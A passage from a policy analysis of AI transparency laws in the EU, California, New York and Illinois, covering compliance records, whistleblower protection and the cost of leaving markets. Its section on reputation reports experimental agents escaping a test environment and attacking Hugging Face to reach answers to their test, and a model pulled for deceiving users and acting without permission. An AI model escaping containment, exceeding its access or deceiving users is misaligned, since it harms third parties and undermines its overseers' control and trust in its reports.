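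Companies were slow to comply while nobody could fine them. In March 2026, almost eight months after the duty took effect, only four providers had published a summary, all of them for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has tracked the summaries since then. By early December, its list of graded summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 28 providers, among them all six developers that the American laws probably cover. Because the duty had not changed, the approach of enforcement is the obvious explanation, although some providers may have needed time to prepare.

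AI Accountability Lab's best-known figures come from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which it posted five days after enforcement began. The figures are rougher than the title suggests. The Lab found 39 summaries but evaluated 38. It counted models, not companies, so the same developer could have some models with summaries and others without. It also left out models for which enforcement begins only in 2027, so 20 is not the total number of models without a summary.

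"Missing" means only that the researchers could not find a summary. They found some on pages they reached almost by accident, and they found OpenAI's in a general help article about the AI Act. They also had to decide when two related models need separate summaries. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab counted Sol's summary as missing, but acknowledged that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate one if Sol is built on Luna.

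By early December the Lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one. Of those 46, Google had 14, Anthropic six, OpenAI four, Microsoft one, and Meta and xAI none. These totals do not give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and because the 80 include summaries for Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and whose summaries are not due until 2027. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei appear on neither list, though the Lab had found no summaries from them in August.

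The Lab also grades the quality of each summary. *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a method with 242 questions, each weighted from 1 to 25 by how important the researchers judged it to be. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people such as copyright holders can find and understand it. The researchers assume that a company's statements are true unless the summary contains discrepancies, so a good grade does not confirm that the company has described its data accurately.

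None of the six developers' summaries earned more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. Smaller providers that build open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, earned A grades. In August the Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most companies that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not state which version, so it is hard for a publisher to tell whether a model was trained on its work.

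The comparison with small providers is not entirely fair. A developer that trains only on openly licensed data can list its sources at little risk, but a company facing copyright lawsuits may give its opponents evidence by doing so. For that company, most of the burden of a full summary comes from what it reveals, and very little from writing it. The same could be true of a safety framework that committed a developer to numerical thresholds, or of an audit that revealed broken promises.

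The Lab concludes that most providers are complying in form only, to avoid their actual obligations. The Lab wants more disclosure, and the AI Office, which is investigating compliance, may be more lenient. Regardless of the grades, most of the leading developers had not already been doing what the law required. They published nothing until enforcement was near, and then supplied summaries for only some models.

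### How much easy compliance can tell us

Skeptics can point to the safety frameworks as evidence that the American laws add little burden. "The companies that SB 53 would apply to are basically already doing these things," Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). On this view, the laws mainly ensure that developers keep doing what they already do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments. A company has little reason to move its staff, or to withhold a model from California, to avoid publishing a document it already publishes.

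The opposing view accepts all of this but holds that if legislators require only what companies already do, high compliance shows little about how those companies would treat a stricter rule. *SB 53*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, called the bill's approach "very light-touch". CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, and it describes the measures with the widest support as a "minimum common denominator". Industry opposition helps explain which proposals survived.

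A developer that would accept costly safety rules and one that would evade them both have reason to publish a framework they have already written, so publication does not help an observer tell them apart. Similarly, if a town sets a speed limit of 60 miles an hour on a road where everyone already drives at 55, every driver will comply, but the police will not learn who would slow down for a limit of 40.

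These two views are compatible, because one concerns the present laws and the other concerns what to expect from stricter ones. The skeptics are largely right about the framework requirement. Developers would save little by avoiding it, and that will remain true as long as regulators accept the kind of framework that companies already write. The skeptics' argument does not apply to the Illinois audit, and it is only partly persuasive for California's reports on internal use.

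The EU training-data summaries give some idea of how developers respond when a law requires more than they already publish. The leading American developers kept selling models in Europe, but they published their summaries late and disclosed less than the template requires. This is a single example, and it concerns copyright more than safety, but it suggests that developers are more likely to respond to an unwelcome disclosure duty by publishing late and disclosing too little than by leaving the market.

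Even the high compliance with SB 53 is partly an assumption. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards by which others judge them.

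California could still make compliance harder without passing a new law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices the state faces early in implementation. If officials accept general descriptions, developers can keep reusing what they have. If officials insist on specific thresholds and named decision-makers, several companies would have to make commitments that reviewers could not find in their frameworks in 2026, and would have more reason to avoid the law.

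## Do reputation and staff punish a developer that visibly evades?

When a developer has visibly fallen short on disclosure, the main penalty so far has been bad press. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI denied both accusations and released several new models between the two. State officials responded far more forcefully after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, but that was a security failure rather than a disclosure failure.

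The fines are small, so the skeptics' claim depends on exposure harming a developer in other ways, such as by driving away customers, staff or investors, or by drawing more scrutiny from regulators.

### How exposure would have to work

Reputation deters a developer only if several things happen in turn:

1. Someone can see that the developer has departed from a promise or a rule. This requires a specific promise and something to compare it with.
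2. A watchdog, journalist, rival or employee publicizes the departure.
3. Customers, staff, investors or officials act on the news. The evidence would be canceled contracts, resignations, a lower valuation or an investigation, beyond what similar companies experienced at the same time.
4. The developer expects all this and takes it into account beforehand, for instance by finishing a risk assessment before it releases the model.

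Suppose a developer could earn an extra $20 million by skipping an assessment and launching two weeks early. If the chance of being exposed is 80%, and exposure has a 10% chance of driving customers away, the lost business would have to exceed $250 million to make skipping unprofitable. If exposure were certain, that figure would fall only to $200 million. For companies that outsiders already watch closely, deterrence therefore depends mostly on how strongly people respond to exposure.

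### The accusations under SB 53

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

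OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

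The accusation reached the press quickly, within about a week of the release. But it soon became an argument over how to interpret a sentence OpenAI wrote. A business customer deciding whether to cancel would have had to study the framework and take a side. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The September accusation was easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during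 the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that had just been in the news.

Even without a tier, the public has some information about Astra's loss-of-control risk. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring, as well as evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. But OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to each tier, so without one, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards it had promised for Astra.

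Neither accusation has been proven. OpenAI could be right about the February wording, and it might persuade a court that its Preparedness evaluations satisfied the newer framework in substance. The missing tiers look harder to explain, because the company chose the categories itself months earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated test environment. About 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) then spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

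Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Even so, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding an explanation, and California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

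California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

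The state bases one claim on California's law against unfair business practices and the other on its public nuisance law. It does not seek the penalty in SB 53 under either claim. The first law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support that claim, but the state did not need a frontier AI law to sue.

The possible penalties for OpenAI range widely, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. An order restricting its tests could delay new models.

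The case also shows that publicity alone can leave many incidents undisclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also alleges that even under subpoena, OpenAI supplied mainly public material, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

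California had financial reasons to be lenient. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California sued OpenAI anyway, which supports the skeptics' view that officials will punish serious and visible misconduct by a leading developer.

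Officials also considered stricter rules for the whole industry. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. Nine days later he issued an executive order that raises the possibility of placing outside verifiers inside frontier companies, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. In November the state recommended safety standards and ongoing oversight for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

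Some of these measures might have come without the attack. To the extent that the attack contributed to them, OpenAI's failure will also burden its competitors. That makes the penalty less targeted, but it also gives competitors a reason to want OpenAI to behave well.

### Do staff leave?

A developer might fear losing researchers more than paying a fine, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Some employees have resigned over safety, but they mostly cited the technology or the company's priorities, not its published documents.

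Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after about four months and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), an article on the partisan news site RedState. His resignation is a poor example of staff leaving a company that discloses too little, because Anthropic's safety framework was graded above those of its main American rivals.

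William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 over its pursuit of human-level AI, the San Francisco Public Press reports. He later joined 12 other former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a public letter, *A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to stop discouraging employees from speaking out. The letter is more relevant to disclosure than his resignation is, but it does not show that secrecy caused the signatories to leave.

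Other employees have warned of risks without leaving. California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write a September 2026 paper urging the government to learn more about AI systems that automate AI research.

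Support for regulation does not show that staff leave over poor disclosure. An engineer can want stricter laws, think her employer publishes too little, and still stay because the pay is good or she believes she can do more from the inside. A few prominent departures are not enough to test the claim about talent. Researchers would have to compare the change in resignations and rejected job offers after a disclosure failure with the change at competing companies over the same period.

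Staff can also influence a company without leaving. In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is the best example of a developer acting before a release rather than after. But the concern was the model's behavior, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a normal decision about a product that would not have served users well, so fear of public criticism may have played no part.

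Employees who speak out can also suffer more than the company they criticize. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead its AI ethics team, after she protested a colleague's dismissal, and she later said she had feared she would never work in technology again. Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that people leaving OpenAI would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. An employee whose shares are worth several million dollars has a strong reason to keep quiet.

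### What whistleblower protection adds

Employees can see evasion that no outsider could detect, but the value of a law protecting whistleblowers depends heavily on whom it covers. Suppose a company promises a particular test in its framework and reports in its system card that it completed the test, but 20 employees know that it did not. If each of them independently has a 2% chance of reporting this, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the combined chance rises to 64%. But if only five of the 20 are protected and the rest stay silent, the combined chance is 23%.

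LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows that the answer depends on what a person reports. SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53, such as a false statement or a broken framework | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
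| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with no law broken | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger, with no law broken | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly on its response and inform the board every quarter.

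Critics consider this protection too narrow. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee, but amendments in early September 2025 restricted the new protection to staff in safety roles. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads and found that it protected fewer people in narrower circumstances. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk might cause.

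The criticism is strongest for dangers that break no rule. LawAI's reading is more reassuring about evasion of the disclosure duties themselves, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to break its own framework or lie about its risks, so that protection now covers employees who report either violation.

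Excluding contractors is harder to defend. LawAI notes that companies often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The contractor who ran a test may be best placed to know that the company misreported it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower scope, saying that companies needed to protect trade secrets and that some people might abuse broader protections.

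According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, one amendment removed protection for contractors. Another replaced public disclosure of the risks from internal use with confidential summaries for the state. As a result, the public depends more on insiders for this information, and the law protects fewer of them.

There is a small opening for arbitrage because California's whistleblower protection applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A developer could reduce the number of protected witnesses by assigning sensitive tests to contractors or to staff elsewhere. New York would be a poor choice for this work, because its general whistleblower law extends to contractors and, according to LawAI, covers significant harm to even one person.

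The penalties for retaliation are also weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum for other breaches. An employee can sue as well, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages, but an article in Tech Policy Press argues that ambiguities about remedies will make cases long and expensive.

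Whistleblowing under SB 53 would not necessarily damage a company's reputation either. The law protects reports made to officials or within the company, and according to the California Legislature's summary, reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests. An employee's report could therefore start an investigation without customers hearing of it. The report's effect would depend on whether the attorney general has enough expertise to act on it.

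### Deterrence or late correction?

The second accusation against OpenAI is a rough test of whether public criticism deters evasion. The company had already faced such criticism in February for allegedly ignoring its own framework. It then wrote a more specific framework and released three models without the tiers it had promised. This case does not support the claim that reputation keeps developers to their commitments. If the Midas Project is right, the February criticism did not prevent a second lapse, and if OpenAI is right that it complied throughout, there was no evasion to deter.

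A list of public disputes leaves out cases where a company considered skipping an assessment but did not for fear of exposure, and such cases could be common. OpenAI is also only one company, and an unusually prominent one. A less famous developer would probably attract less criticism for the same omission, though it might find a lost customer harder to replace.

When publicity has changed developers' behavior, the change has mostly come late. OpenAI promised better-isolated tests and more monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. Publicity does not always bring even a late correction, as the unfulfilled Seoul pledges show. The EU training-data summaries suggest that developers respond more to approaching fines than to criticism.

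A developer that skips a promised assessment today can expect some bad press. It risks much more if the model later causes harm, because a prosecutor can use the broken promise to argue that the company misled the public, as California is doing with OpenAI's assurances about its tests. Reputation and litigation therefore deter a developer mainly to the extent that it expects its model to cause harm.

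## Would leaving California, New York or the EU cost more than complying?

For the leading developers, leaving any of these markets would cost far more than complying with its transparency rules. Anthropic, for example, could lose hundreds of millions of dollars by keeping a new model out of the EU for ten weeks, while the paperwork under New York's law would probably cost it less than $3 million a year. So the skeptics are right that these companies are unlikely to leave. But a company that stays can still comply badly, which may be its cheapest option where fines are small.

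### Moving an office or leaving a market

A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin and kept selling to Californians might pay less tax, but the transparency laws would still apply to it because they also cover developers based elsewhere. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

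To escape these duties, a developer has to stop offering its models in the jurisdiction, and even that may not be enough. The RAISE Act covers models developed in New York as well as those deployed there (National Law Review, 2026). A company that trained a frontier model at a lab in Manhattan would remain covered even if it had no customers in the state.

It is less clear that leaving California would free a developer from SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act explicitly covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, and that SB 53 has no such limit. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and doesn't mention where it sells. Read literally, the law would require a framework even from a company that trained its model in Texas and blocked every user in California.

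A court might refuse to apply a state law that broadly, because the US Constitution restricts how far states can regulate conduct elsewhere. A developer that still had offices in San Francisco would have a much weaker case. In his signing statement, Governor Newsom spoke of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. He was presenting the law as a blueprint for other states, so the statement does not settle how far the law itself reaches.

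New York's wording is not entirely clear either. Suppose an insurance company in Albany uses a model that runs on servers in Virginia. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the RAISE Act as covering developers who make their models available in New York, which would include this model's developer. The developer might argue that its model operates only in Virginia. No court has considered the question, since the law does not take effect until January.

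These doubts make leaving less attractive, because a company might give up its customers in a state and still have to comply with that state's law.

### When withholding would pay

Withholding a model from a jurisdiction makes financial sense only if

*C* + *P* > *R* × *s* × (*d* / 365) × *m*

The left side is what the company saves. *C* is the compliance cost it avoids, and *P* is the expected fine if it launched. The right side is what the company loses. *R* is its annual worldwide revenue, *s* is the jurisdiction's share of that revenue, *d* is the number of days it withholds the model, and *m* is the margin, the part of each dollar of lost sales that the company would have kept after paying to serve those customers.

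*C* is easy to overestimate. A company that delays a launch has to do the same paperwork when it does launch, so it only postpones most of the cost. If it withholds one new model but keeps selling other frontier models in the same place, it still needs a safety framework and saves only the work specific to the new model.

### What compliance costs

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) contains one of the few published estimates of the work needed to comply with a frontier AI law. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

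Rinehart did not convert these hours into dollars, but the LessWrong version of his earlier study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, cites wages of $42.67 an hour for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. At those wages, the first year would cost about $46,000 if compliance officers did all the work at the low estimate of hours, and about $283,000 if lawyers did it all at the high estimate. Even if the company hired outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour for all 2,810 hours, it would pay $2.8 million.

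These figures are rough. AEI's version of the study, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". For example, the language models' first-year estimates for one California privacy rule ranged from 90 to 580 hours, while the official figure was 120. Rinehart's June 2025 exercise also predates the amendments that narrowed the RAISE Act.

Still, Rinehart opposed the bill and had little reason to understate its cost. Even at ten times his estimate, the paperwork would cost $28 million at the outside lawyers' rate, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue.

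The estimate also leaves out the costs of revealing sensitive information and of being bound by a published promise. Nobody has published a credible dollar figure for these costs, and they could easily exceed the cost of writing the document.

### What the markets are worth

Anthropic, which filed for a public share sale in October 2026, had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for nearly two thirds of the 2025 total. All other countries together brought in a little over a third, so the EU's share must be smaller than that.

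In September 2025, nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But consumers account for only a small part of Anthropic's income. In 2025 it earned $789 million from subscriptions and about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage, so the number of users in a region is a poor measure of what Anthropic would lose by leaving it.

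OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT's search features had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026. Most of them may pay nothing, but if just 2% paid $20 a month, OpenAI would earn $891 million a year from them, excluding business customers.

Anthropic's revenue from any one American state has to be guessed. California produces about 14% of US economic output, New York 8% and Illinois 4%. If Anthropic's American sales were split among the states in the same proportions, California would provide about 9% of its worldwide revenue, New York 5% and Illinois a little under 3%. California's true share is probably higher, because so many software companies are based there.

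### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic withheld a new model from the EU for 71 days, which is how long Europeans waited for the web version of its Claude 3 Opus, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026). Anthropic earned about $35 billion over the 12 months to 30 September 2026, as the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports. The EU's share of this is not public, so take a hypothetical 15%. The revenue at stake would be

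$35 billion × 0.15 × 71 / 365 = $1.02 billion

The margin is harder to choose. Anthropic's operating margin was 8% in the quarter to June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That figure is too low to use here, because it subtracts research and salary costs that the company would pay whether or not it sold the model in Europe.

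Another approach is to subtract only computing costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that these were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves a margin of 45%. This figure is also rough. It could be too low because some of the computing power probably goes into training, which would continue without European customers, but it could be too high because it leaves out the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell Claude.

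| | 71-day delay | Absence for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| EU revenue at stake (15% share, hypothetical) | $1.02 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Loss at an 8% margin | $82 million | $420 million |
| Loss at a 45% margin | $460 million | $2.36 billion |

These figures are an upper bound for a delay at this level of revenue, because they assume that Anthropic would sell nothing in the EU for 71 days. Its older models would stay on sale, and most customers would probably keep using them while they waited. Developers could also use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's API from the first day, so the company did not withhold that model from everyone.

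The bound would rise if revenue kept growing. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and if that pace held for a year, every figure in the table would almost double. The calculation also leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay and never return.

Withholding a new model from the EU to avoid $2.8 million in compliance costs would cost Anthropic more than it saved if over 0.6% of its EU revenue depended on that model, assuming a 45% margin. If the EU's broader duties cost ten times as much, the threshold would be about 6%. A flagship model could easily affect sales by more than that, though a minor one might not.

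So far the example assumes that *P* is zero, as it would be for a company confident that its launch was lawful. If the company instead saw a 10% chance of the largest EU fine, which would be $1.05 billion on revenue of $35 billion, the expected fine would be $105 million. If a fifth of EU revenue depended on the new model, the delay would cost at most $92 million at a 45% margin, so waiting would be cheaper as long as the company used the time to remove the legal problem.

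The same reasoning rarely applies in California. Fines add at most $1 million per violation to the left side of the formula, while 71 days of Californian sales at a 45% margin would yield about $276 million. Even if only 2% of those sales depended on the new model, a company facing several maximum fines would do better to launch.

### Why leaving one state achieves little

A safety framework published for one jurisdiction can be read everywhere. If Anthropic left New York but stayed in California, it would still have to publish its framework under California's law. It would avoid only New York's separate requirements, such as disclosing its ownership and paying its share of the cost of administering New York's law.

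A developer that wanted to avoid publishing a framework altogether would have to leave California, New York and Illinois, and a court might still apply SB 53 to it. Based on the rough shares above, the three states provide about 17% of Anthropic's revenue, or $5.9 billion a year. Each additional state that adopts the same requirement increases the revenue a developer would lose by avoiding it, but adds little to the cost of complying, because the developer would already have written the framework.

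The Illinois audit is an exception because no other state requires one. A developer could in principle avoid it by leaving only Illinois, provided that the law stopped applying once the developer had no business there. At a 45% margin, Anthropic would give up roughly $400 million a year by leaving. The audit fees would be unlikely to come close to that, but a company that expected the published report to reveal serious violations might consider costs beyond the fees.

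Even these estimates probably understate the cost of leaving a state, because large customers operate in more than one. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over 12 months, and that its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic blocked users in Illinois, a national bank would have to find another model for its staff in Chicago, and it might then use that model in all its offices.

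Anthropic would also need Amazon and Google to help enforce the block, because their cloud services handled 47% of its sales in 2025. They would have to identify and refuse the affected customers. Both develop competing models that they could offer those customers instead.

### Staying and complying poorly

A company that stays in California can still choose how well to comply. Suppose full compliance with SB 53 would cost a hypothetical developer with Anthropic's revenue $5 million a year, including the cost of revealing things it would rather keep private, while a vague framework and thin reports would cost it $1 million. Suppose also that California is certain to discover one violation and impose the maximum fine.

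| Choice in California | Compliance | Fine | Lost earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply fully | $5 million | None | None | $5 million |
| Comply poorly | $1 million | $1 million | None | $2 million |
| Leave for a year | None | None | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Complying poorly is the cheapest choice here, even though the company is sure to be caught. That would change only if the state proved more than four violations and each drew the maximum fine, or if exposure led to lawsuits under other laws, as it has for OpenAI.

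The EU's fines change this calculation. With a maximum fine of $1.05 billion, saving $4 million is worthwhile only if the chance of receiving that fine is below 0.4%. The Commission can also fine a company merely for refusing a request for information. It can restrict a model's access to the European market too, so a company that complied poorly to keep its European customers could lose them anyway.

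Developers' delay in publishing training-data summaries fits this calculation, because the Commission could not fine them before August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models in Europe in the second half of 2025. That December, the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that none of these models had come with a meaningful summary.

Companies may still doubt that the Commission will use its full powers. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, The Next Web reports. If developers expect this pressure to make the Commission cautious, they will think a fine is less likely and expect poor compliance to cost less than the legal maximum implies.

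### Threats to leave and what followed

Companies have threatened to leave over AI laws more often than they have left. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI has since expanded in Europe, even as its obligations there have grown. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) describes. The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it requires OpenAI to meet the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by January 2027. ChatGPT has four times the qualifying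 number of users, so OpenAI has a great deal to lose by carrying out Altman's threat.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by moving. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so we don't know whether companies would have left.

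No leading developer has made a comparable departure because of SB 53. Anthropic was still based in San Francisco when it filed for its share sale, ten months after the law took effect. But SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so the response to it cannot show that the warnings about the earlier bill were unfounded.

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large online platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. In response, Meta threatened to block news in Canada and Google threatened to remove news links. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there that August, but Google agreed to pay publishers about 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

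The difference probably reflects what each company would have lost. People use search engines partly to find news, but they visit Facebook mainly for other reasons. Meta could drop news and still sell advertising to almost the same Canadian audience. In the formula, Meta's *s* was the small share of revenue that depended on news, and *C* was a payment it would have had to make every year.

AI models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, so withdrawing would be harder for them than it was for Meta in Canada. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so withholding a new model from one region would put much less of their revenue at risk. The claim that these markets are too valuable to leave is therefore weaker for individual Meta and Google products.

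The departures from China that Lancieri and colleagues cite are also a poor guide to whether companies would leave over transparency laws. Complying with China's censorship rules would have changed what people could find or say on the companies' services. A developer can publish a safety framework without changing its model, unless it promises something in the framework that the model cannot meet.

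### Why token issuers could move

Some businesses respond to stricter enforcement by going elsewhere. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens to investors, usually online. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that the tokens sold by one such project, the DAO, were securities. The same reasoning could apply to many other offerings, so their issuers might have to follow American securities law.

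In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) counted the offerings in eight regions of the world for each month from 2014 to 2021. Europe's average rose from 2.6 offerings a month before the report to 18.7 afterwards, while the average for the other regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7. The study's main result is the difference between these two increases, about 14 offerings a month.

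The result depends partly on how one measures growth. The whole market was booming, and Europe's share of the world's offerings rose only from 43% before the report to 50% after it. If European offerings had grown at the same percentage rate as those elsewhere, there would have been about 760 of them after the report instead of 1,008. The excess is about 4.6 a month, a third of the headline figure of 14. The study also finds a statistically significant effect when it models proportional growth, so the shift does not disappear, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

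It is also unclear how many issuers left the United States. When the researchers ran the same test on North America, they found a small increase relative to other regions, not a fall. New issuers may have chosen Europe over America, or Europe may have grown for other reasons, such as the clear guidance or favorable rules that countries like Switzerland and Malta were offering at about the same time. Sharma and colleagues say their data cannot prove that the American report caused the change.

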